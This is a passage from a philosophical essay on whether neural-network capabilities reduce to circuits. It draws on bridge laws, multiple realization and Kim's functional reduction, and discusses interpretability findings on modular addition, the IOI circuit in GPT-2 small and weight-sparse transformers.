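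For a fixed set of inputs, Geiger and colleagues think an explanation needs to provide little more than this kind of control. But people usually want to know what a system will do in new situations. Suppose the second pair consists of arrows instead of shapes. A system with a separate state for "the second pair matches" could handle the new task by linking arrows to that state. An artificial mapping gives no reason to expect the system to be able to do this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

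Méloux and colleagues mention a more relaxed position, on which several explanations are acceptable as long as each supports prediction and control. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. This standard may be enough for an engineer who wants to change a network's behavior, but not for someone who claims that a capability is nothing over and above a particular circuit.

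### Matching structures and Moulines's objection

Philosophers of science had already discussed whether matching structures are enough for a reduction. From the 1950s, Patrick Suppes, Ernest Adams and later structuralists described theories as collections of mathematical structures instead of sets of sentences. On Adams's account, a reduction pairs each application of the reduced theory, T_R, with an application of the base theory, T_B. If the T_B application obeys the laws of T_B, the T_R application paired with it must obey the laws of T_R. This does not require a separate bridge law for each term.

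C. Ulises Moulines objected in 1984 that such a pairing could hold by chance between theories about unrelated things. For example, a simple electrical circuit and a pendulum with a small swing obey equations of the same form, but nobody thinks pendulums reduce to electrical circuits. Moulines concluded that a reduction must also relate the things the two theories are about, as when physicists say that a gas consists of molecules.

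Causal abstraction partly meets this demand. The mapping assigns each variable to a location in the network, and researchers intervene there to see whether the output changes as predicted. A pendulum and an electrical circuit have no such connection. But the random Pythia models also passed the test, so assigning variables to locations and getting a perfect score does not guarantee that the match comes from the network. With unrestricted mappings, the problem is worse than the coincidental matches Moulines described, because a match is almost guaranteed.

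### Identity, correlation or convention

A mapping has the form philosophers usually expect of a bridge law. It implies statements such as "s = 3 if and only if the activations at L are in one of a certain set of states". Nagel allowed such statements to be true by meaning, by convention or as a matter of fact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing dispute over how to interpret them. Some philosophers think a bridge law need only state that two properties occur together, while others, including Lawrence Sklar and Schaffner, think it states an identity.

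The mappings are partly conventional. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues label the network's internal states by running the algorithm on the same input. Whatever state L is in when the network reads (1, 2, 3) counts as "s = 3". Experiments can still show that the labels are wrong. The input (2, 1, 3) also gives s = 3, so if swapping its state at L into a run on (1, 2, 3) changes the answer from 6, L does not store s.

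A successful mapping is more than a correlation, since the swaps show that the network's states affect the output as the algorithm predicts. But calling it an identity is usually too strong. Suppose two mappings with perfect scores place the same variable in different neurons. If the variable's having a certain value were identical to a state of each neuron, the two neuron states would be identical to each other, which they are not. At most one of the identities could be true, and the scores do not show which. Both mappings could still be correct about which states have which effects.

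An exact mapping, together with the network's equations, is enough to derive the algorithm's equations, for example that s = x + y and that the answer is s + z. If the mapping also works on new kinds of input, it seems fair to call it a factual bridge law, though not an identity.

### From the algorithm to the capability label

The laws derived in this way describe an algorithm, and connecting them to a capability label takes a further step. For the network that adds three numbers, this step is short. Since (x + y) + z is their sum, a network that implements the algorithm gives the right answer to every input that the mapping covers. But "can add" usually means more than this. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it concerns what the network would do under suitable conditions, including on prompts that no one used to test the mapping.

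The second step is mostly missing for "can reason". Researchers might show that a model uses a certain algorithm for syllogisms, but they would still need a principle for deciding which algorithms count as reasoning and which other tasks a reasoner should be able to do. Interchange interventions cannot provide this principle, because they compare a network only with an algorithm that someone has already chosen.

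Even a perfect match between a network and an algorithm does not settle whether the algorithm counts as addition. The five-digit addition network could match an algorithm that looks for carries only in nearby columns, which would also predict the network's failure on 445 + 555. Geiger and colleagues would say that, strictly speaking, the network implements this algorithm and not the correct one. They add that the simpler, correct algorithm may sometimes explain more, for instance if a larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them. The swaps would give the same results whether or not an evaluator called the flawed algorithm addition.

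## What follows if different networks do the same task with different circuits?

A mapping between a network and an algorithm covers only that network. Evaluators say that any network that gets the sums right "can add", but two such networks may work differently inside. Philosophers have used this kind of variety to argue against reducing the mind to the brain. If their argument is sound, it should also apply to capabilities and circuits.

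### The multiple realization argument

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that the same mental state could occur in creatures with very different physical make-up. In 1974 Jerry Fodor used this possibility to defend the independence of psychology from lower-level sciences. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) illustrates the idea with chess. A piece of plastic, a coconut in the sand or an icon on a screen can each be a pawn, because a pawn is defined by its starting position and legal moves rather than by any physical property.

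The argument relies on the notion of a kind, a class of things that a science can state laws about. Copper is a kind in chemistry, while "things bought on a Tuesday" is not. For networks, the argument runs as follows:

1. To reduce a capability, a bridge law must link it, as a kind in the theory of capabilities, to a kind in the theory of circuits.
2. Networks can have the same capability through different circuits, and nobody can list all of these circuits in advance.
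3. So the only thing in the theory of circuits that matches the capability is an open-ended disjunction: circuit A, or circuit B, or circuit C, and so on.
4. Such a disjunction is not a kind.
5. So no bridge law exists, and the capability does not reduce to circuits.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and modular addition is a good test of it because several teams have reverse-engineered large numbers of networks that perform this task.

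### Clock and Pizza

Nanda and colleagues found that their network places numbers on circles and adds the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the Clock and describes a different one, the Pizza, in networks that add modulo 59. The Pizza also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between the positions of the two numbers being added. Adding angles requires the network to multiply coordinates of one position by coordinates of the other, which attention can do. Finding a midpoint requires only addition, and the rest of the Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute.

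On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 all make 8, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 4 to the center. Pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in. However, the midpoint moves towards the center as the two numbers get further apart, and all the lines cross there.

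For a circle with frequency f, the two algorithms give answer c these logits:

Clock: cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

Pizza: |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the center. On the clock face (n = 12, f = 1), the right answer, 8, gets these logits:

| Sum | Steps between the numbers | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
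| 3 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

For 1 + 7, the Pizza gives every answer a logit of 0, so it cannot distinguish 8 from 10, the answer to 2 + 8. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles got every answer right.

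To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, relative to its variation among all pairs. A low value suggests a Pizza, because distance then accounts for most of the variation. Their example Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each number's representation. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the Pizza network, as one would expect if the network begins by adding the two representations, and 33% in the Clock network.

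The amount of attention largely determines which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues mixed each head's normal attention pattern with a constant one, in proportions α and 1 − α. Networks mostly learned the Pizza below a certain value of α and the Clock above it. Wider networks switched at a higher value. Some networks may combine the two, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

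Many networks fit neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers represented numbers on circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. This supports the claim in premise 2 that nobody can list the circuits in advance.

### Two readings of the same networks

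Networks that combine permutations provide a different kind of evidence. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general algorithm for such tasks, based on what mathematicians call a representation. This assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one permutation after the other. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives answer c the logit

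tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), twice the Clock's logit. The Clock is therefore a special case of this algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues reported finding the algorithm in networks trained on seven tasks, with two architectures and four training runs for each. But when they trained 50 networks on permutations of five objects, the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. They concluded that networks learn circuits from a shared family ("weak universality") but not the same specific circuits ("strong universality").

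In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup with 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six. Except in one very simple case, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. Over 99% of the neurons responded to cosets, which are sets of permutations such as "all those that send object 1 to place 5". In their example of a neuron for this set, each input permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the two contributions add up to zero if and only if the combined permutation is in the set. If the neuron is active, object 1 did not end up in place 5. With five objects and five places there are 25 such sets, and knowing which of them contain a permutation is enough to identify it among the 120 possible.

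The matrix-based formula fitted the logits well because the trace correlates with the number of cosets that two permutations share. To distinguish the two accounts, Stander and colleagues replaced the neurons' ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value. If the coset account is right, this should lower the loss, because a neuron should be active whenever its inputs fail to cancel, whether their sum is positive or negative. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a result that would not follow from the matrix account.

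The coset account gave Wu and colleagues an accuracy guarantee of 0%. Every network they examined fitted both descriptions, since its neurons responded to cosets and each neuron drew on a single representation. Their own account combines the two and explains how the neurons work together. It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

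Two published circuits for a task are therefore not always two realizers of it. The matrix and coset accounts, for example, are incomplete descriptions of the same networks, so their disagreement does not support premise 2. Clock and Pizza, by contrast, were meant to describe different networks.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that even Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 13 of the numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 (3, 10, 17 and so on), and seven leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 (10, 23, 36 and so on). Only 10 is in both groups, so the two remainders identify it.

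These lists are cosets. A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. Each neuron is active for one such set. As in the Clock, the network finds the right answer by adding up the effects from several frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, almost every neuron's input was the sum of a simple wave in a and a simple wave in b. Over a wide range of training settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not lower accuracy, although later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

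The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network uses m random frequencies, the right answer has a logit of m, and with probability at least ρ it leads every other answer by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a 10% lead (ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.1) when n = 59, and eight are enough when n = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, credits this framework with unifying all the known algorithms for modular addition.

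In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then questioned whether the Clock exists in practice. They plotted the joint input to all the first-layer neurons with a given frequency, for every pair of numbers. The points would form a circle if the network had already added the angles, a disc if it had taken midpoints, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if it had kept the two numbers separate.

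Both Clock and Pizza networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, produced a disc. A different design, which feeds the two numbers into the MLP side by side, produced a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared where neurons respond most strongly in 703 networks (or, according to an appendix, 703 of each of four designs). On a measure where 0 means identical, the supposed Clock and Pizza networks differed by 0.024, while each differed by about 0.1 from networks that simply add the two representations. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

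Yet the networks still count as Clocks by the measure that Zhong and colleagues introduced. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network tested, far above the cutoff of 0.6. The paper also warns against relying on how well a formula fits, because the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance in logits that come from the Pizza formula. The findings about midpoints and Clocks may both be correct, since the first concerns the first layer and the second concerns the final logits. A network could start with midpoints and still produce logits that hardly depend on how far apart the numbers are.

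### How finely to describe a circuit

The number of realizers depends on how much detail a description includes:

| What two networks must share to count as the same realizer | Realizers of modular addition |
|---|---|
| The right answers | One, which includes networks that memorize every sum |
| The use of approximate cosets | One, for the networks that McCracken and colleagues studied |
| The formula for the logits | At least two if some networks are Clocks |
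| The frequencies | About 3.8 million possible sets of five when n = 113 |
| The exact weights | One for each network |

Premise 2 is trivially true at the bottom of the table and false at the top. Philosophers call this dependence on the level of detail the problem of grain. Anyone who uses the multiple realization argument has to choose a level and justify the choice by something other than the answer it gives.

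One reasonable policy is to describe circuits in as much detail as the capability. If the claim is only that the network gets every sum right, the difference between Clock and Pizza is irrelevant. A more detailed claim might include how accuracy falls when the network is damaged. With one circle left, a Pizza network fails on all pairs that are certain distances apart, while a Clock network's accuracy does not depend on distance. At this level of detail, the networks differ in both circuit and capability, so a bridge law could link each capability to its own circuit.

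Evaluators can also divide capabilities too finely, for example by listing arithmetic and calendar questions as two capabilities when a model uses one circuit for both. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

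In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that different species seem to realize the same mental state differently only because philosophers describe mental states broadly and brain states in fine physical and chemical detail. Neuroscientists instead divide the brain into areas partly by function and apply the same divisions to different individuals and species. Animals that share a mental state may therefore also share a brain state in the neuroscientists' sense.

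McGrath and Russin reply that this strategy fails for artificial networks. To say that a network and a person share a brain area, one would have to define the area purely by what it does. The prefrontal cortex, for example, would be whatever carries out executive function, in neurons or in silicon. Executive function would then have a single realizer, but that realizer would itself have many physical forms, so the same problem would arise one level down.

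The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is open to a similar objection, since Clock and Pizza would be two ways of realizing it. But it is more than a new name for modular addition, because it does not cover a network that has memorized every sum, and experiments could have contradicted its predictions about frequencies. There is therefore a good case for counting it as a kind in the theory of circuits. However, the abstract algorithm is too general to entail that a network gets every sum right, so a derivation still needs the logit formula of a particular implementation.

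### Bridge laws with several realizers

A reductionist can also accept that Clock and Pizza are different realizers and reject premise 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clapp (2001) and Walter (2006) argued that a higher-level kind can be identical to a disjunction of lower-level kinds. The bridge law would then be

x adds modulo n if and only if x is a Clock, or x is a Pizza, or …

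The derivation is done separately for each circuit. The argument given earlier for the Clock formula works for any positive weights on the frequencies. The Pizza formula is the Clock formula with a weight of |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| on each frequency f, and this weight is never 0 if n is an odd prime. The right answer therefore has the highest logit in a Pizza as well, though the margin can be small, because the weight on a single circle can be as low as 0.03 for n = 59.

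The dots at the end of the bridge law are a problem because they have to cover networks whose algorithms nobody has worked out, as well as networks that memorize every sum. If the list can include any network that gives the right answers, the bridge law becomes the tautology that networks that add are networks that add. Limiting the list to a finite number of algorithms that researchers understand avoids this, but then "if and only if" is probably false.

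Foad Dizadji-Bahmani, Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann (2010) hold that multiple realization does not harm Nagelian reduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a bridge law need only state that two properties occur together. This undermines premise 1, which requires a link between kinds.

The derivations for modular addition support them. Their only bridge law, the convention about the largest logit, holds for both Clock and Pizza networks. The networks differ in their circuit laws, which belong to T_B, and Nagel's model doesn't require every network to have the same circuit law. The multiple realization argument is stronger against "can reason", because no convention about outputs determines which answers count as reasoning. A bridge law for that label would have to refer to something inside the network, and networks may differ internally.

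Deriving adding separately from each network's circuit does not show that adding is identical to any one type of circuit, just as rival mappings with perfect scores could not all be identities. Each network's adding could still be identical to the operation of its own circuit, a view known as token identity. Fodor's supporters can object that this explains why each network adds but not what the networks have in common. Kim accepts that limitation in proposing to reduce a capability separately in each kind of system.

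### Two senses of autonomy

McGrath and Russin argue that multiple realization supports the ontological autonomy of psychology but not its methodological autonomy. Ontological autonomy means that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds in neuroscience. They think multiple realization supports this claim provided that a kind cannot be identical to a wildly varied disjunction. Methodological autonomy means that researchers can and must study the mind without studying what realizes it. Many people have taken multiple realization to mean that psychologists can ignore the brain, which McGrath and Russin argue confuses the two claims.

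In the chess example, someone who knows the rules learns nothing about pawns by examining the pieces. But someone working out the rules by watching a game could notice that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. A set made of coconuts might lack this clue, but the clue would still be useful with an ordinary set.

McGrath and Russin use the distinction to argue against both sides of an old debate. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn dismissed neural networks as at best "mere implementations" of the symbolic processes that psychologists already studied. McGrath and Russin answer that an implementation can be informative when the theory it implements is vague. For instance, if a language model turns out to implement syntactic structure, linguists may learn from its particular version that their theory of syntax needs revising.

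Bechtel and Mundale made the same inference in reverse, arguing that mental states do not have multiple realizers because neuroscience has contributed a great deal to psychology. That follows only if multiple realization would make neuroscience irrelevant, which McGrath and Russin deny. McGrath and Russin's conclusion covers only multiple realization, since there may be other reasons to study the mind without looking at the brain.

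Modular addition, like chess, has agreed rules, so the discovery of the Pizza algorithm didn't change anyone's idea of what modular addition is, although it did show which sums a damaged network would get wrong. Evaluators have no such agreed rules for reasoning. If two models with the same score on syllogisms turned out to use very different circuits, evaluators might decide that "can reason" covers two capabilities, or that one of the models was not reasoning. Findings about circuits could therefore change what "can reason" means, even if no single circuit is identical to reasoning.

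## Can a capability be reduced one network at a time?

Jaegwon Kim responded to multiple realization by proposing to reduce pain separately in humans, lizards and octopuses. Such a local reduction does not require all creatures in pain to share a neural state. Applied to neural networks, it would explain how one model does a task without explaining how other models do it.

Kim's functional reduction has three steps:

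1. Define the property by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes.
2. Find what fills this role in a given kind of system.
3. Explain how the filler plays the role.

Kim's standard example is the gene. Biologists defined genes as whatever passes on inherited traits, then discovered that stretches of DNA do this. Molecular biology explains how cells copy DNA and use it to make proteins. The definition in the first step depends on what people mean by "gene", while the other two steps require experiments.

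### Roles and fillers

The philosopher David Lewis had developed a similar approach in the 1960s and 1970s. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, consider it an improvement on Nagel's model, in which a bridge law is an extra premise. In Lewis's version, the bridge law is the conclusion of an argument:

1. Pain is the state that plays a certain role (for example, injuries cause it and it causes wincing).
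2. In humans, the firing of C-fibers plays that role.
3. So, in humans, pain is the firing of C-fibers.

"The firing of C-fibers" stands in for whatever long description neuroscientists eventually give. The identity follows from the premises, so no one needs to propose it as a separate hypothesis. But the argument works only if exactly one state in the system plays the role.

Descriptions of roles often refer to other roles. People who believe it is raining take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so the role of the belief involves a desire. Defining beliefs and desires in terms of each other looks circular. Butterfield and Gomes explain that Lewis avoids the circle by defining all the mental states at once, through the whole pattern of their causes and effects.

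According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, filler functionalists identify pain with the state that plays the role, while role functionalists identify it with the higher-order property of having some state that plays the role. On the filler view, "pain" works like "the mayor", which refers to one person in Paris and another in Rome. On the role view, being in pain is like being a mayor, which is true of both people.

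The filler view suits a reduction better because it identifies pain with something physical. But evaluators who say that two models have the same ability seem to mean the role, since test scores show that something in each model fills that role without showing what it is.

### A circuit for completing a sentence

The best-known attempt to find the filler for a language task is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which investigated how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

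They defined the role as giving "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small succeeded 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. The definition matters, because *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model. That figure may come from a stricter standard, under which the model also fails if a third word beats both names. The average probability of the right name was just 49%, so other words often had substantial probability.

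A simple algorithm would be enough for the task: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that work roughly in this way:

| Class of heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on the first one's position |
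| Induction heads | Pass on the same position, which they find by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring this information to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if someone disables the regular name movers |

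The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for "subject", here John. The descriptions depend on each other in the way Lewis described, because S-inhibition heads are defined as the heads that redirect the name movers.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits and then for heads that affect those heads. Their main tool was path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. They also tested what each class of head does. For example, they simulated a name mover attending entirely to a single name. That name was among the five most likely tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

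Other experiments showed that the duplicate-token and induction heads mostly pass later heads the position of the first "John", rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues changed the position information in these heads' output, which reduced the correct name's lead by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads directly did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

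Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place throughout, and disabling every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore only part of the filler, so this explanation leaves Kim's third step incomplete.

### How well the circuit fills the role

Wang and colleagues used three tests. Let M be the whole model, let C be the circuit with averages replacing the activity of the heads outside it, and let F be the average lead of the right name.

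Faithfulness compares F(C) with F(M). The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead of 3.56.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike after researchers disable the same heads in both. Suppose a model has two circuits, each of which can do the task alone. Either circuit would be faithful but incomplete, because disabling all its heads would stop the circuit from working but not the model. For the IOI circuit, disabling random sets of heads or a whole class of heads produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. But a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's lead.

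Minimality requires that every head be needed. To test each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. Every head passed, though some changed the lead by only about 1% of its original value.

The results create a problem for Lewis's argument, which needs exactly one thing to fill the role. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers was about as faithful as the full one. The simpler circuit did worse when Wang and colleagues disabled random sets of heads or whole classes of them, which is a reason to prefer the full circuit. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found large differences from the model for both circuits. It is therefore safer to say that the 26 heads are a large part of what plays the role than to identify the ability with them.

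The 87% figure also depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in several ways. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave a typical score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name.

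The score also depends on whether one averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's leads are 3 and 2. The average leads are equal, so the score is 100%. If one first computes a percentage for each prompt, 75% and 200%, the average is 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and Miller and colleagues found that computing the percentages first gave substantially higher scores.

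Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that such extremes are mostly harmless because they tend to occur when the model barely responds to the difference between two prompts, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

The choice of ablation method is harder to dismiss because it partly determines what the circuit has to do. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages taken over similar sentences with three different names. Those averages still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Setting activations to zero would remove that information too, so the circuit would also have to include whatever makes the model produce a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that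 one cannot separate the task from the ablation method. In Kim's terms, choosing a method is part of defining the role, which is the first step of a reduction.

### Other prompts

A reduction can cover only the cases in which the same filler plays the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a local reduction may cover a species, an individual or even an individual under certain conditions. For GPT-2 small, those conditions include the wording of the prompt.

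The simple algorithm should fail if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead had no such effect. Knowing the circuit thus helped them predict a weakness of the model, although the model still did much better than the algorithm would.

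Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit by itself on similar prompts:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's lead | Circuit's lead | Circuit's lead divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better than the model because of the ablation. In the full model, an important S-inhibition head divides its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John". The circuit has no connection that would carry information about the repeated "Mary" to this head, so the head concentrates on "John" and the circuit gets the right answer. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the original heads again, with some added connections. The filler was therefore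 mostly the same, but the original description was too narrow.

Circuits can also vary from prompt to prompt within one network. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model got right. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name mover uses this mark to find the name. If the indirect object comes first, this method can't work, and the same name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead fell into many small groups according to wording.

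Wu and colleagues also found that different wordings activate different circuits in both models. In one case, subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups with almost no connections in common. This need not conflict with Nainani and colleagues' finding that the heads stay the same, since their study only added mentions of a name to familiar sentences, and a head can keep its function while receiving its information from somewhere else.

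One response is to divide the capability as finely as the circuits. Michael Esfeld and Christian Sachse propose splitting a higher-level kind into "functional sub-types", which the higher-level science can describe in its own terms. For GPT-2 small, each order of the names could be its own subtype, and an evaluator could tell the subtypes apart by reading the prompt. This would be much harder for Pythia-160M, because the possible wordings are unlimited. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible.

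One proposal defines a task as the set of prompts that activate the same circuit. That would make every task match one circuit by definition, so the match would no longer be a discovery. Evaluators would also have to look inside a model to know which task they were testing.

### Other training runs and sizes

The component that performs a function can also change while a model is learning. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over functions like this one, and performance stayed stable.

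The algorithm changed much less than the heads. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect on each stage of the IOI circuit came from the expected classes of heads. The shares were generally above 50%, stayed fairly constant once the circuit had formed, and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, Pythia-160M used no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models did, and heads resembling GPT-2's negative name movers helped the Pythia models by lowering the logit of the wrong name. Tigges and colleagues caution that all their models came from one family and that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

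A more direct test of chance is to train the same design repeatedly from different random starting weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained each of many small designs 50 times, and models the size of GPT-2 small five times. They matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run and scored the similarity, with 1 meaning identical attention patterns. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the least stable of the middle layers. Using weight decay in the optimizer made the heads substantially more consistent.

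Bali and colleagues compared attention heads in general, so their results do not show whether a retrained GPT-2 small would have the same IOI circuit. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a clear case of a different solution to a simpler task, matching distant brackets. One training run was about as accurate as the others but used attention in the first layer instead of the second.

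The evidence supports a reduction of IOI that covers several Pythia models if one describes the filler by its algorithm. If one describes it by particular heads, the reduction may cover only one model at one point in training. If the signals between heads also have to match, it may cover only some of that model's prompts.

### Circuits in sparse networks

Researchers can make the second and third steps easier by training networks whose circuits are simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For 20 simple tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted text equally well.

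One of these was closing a quotation with the right mark, a task Somani also used. The circuit has 12 nodes (such as single neurons) and nine connections. In the first layer, an MLP produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end, where it determines the answer. Unlike the account of IOI, this one includes the MLP.

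Gao and colleagues also tested their circuits by replacing activations with their averages. The circuits still did the tasks when everything else in the network was replaced this way, and performance fell severely when only the circuits were.

For another task, a model had to decide whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a Python list. An attention head estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability were prone to the same failure.

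Sparse networks are inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. An explanation of a sparse network applies only to that network unless researchers can connect it to a dense one. Gao and colleagues report preliminary work on "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense model.

Sparsity also does not guarantee a single circuit for each task. Wu and colleagues found that these sparse models still used different circuits for different wordings of the same task. As the models became sparser, these circuits overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may therefore come from neurons that serve several purposes rather than from a more unified method. Sparsity does allow more detailed explanations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers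 Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can each be explained separately, which is not true of dense models.

### The jade argument

In 1992, Kim argued that multiple realization creates a problem for the higher-level science. The name "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose someone examines a thousand pieces of jade, finds that all are green, and then learns that every piece was jadeite. The sample provides no good reason to think that nephrite is green.

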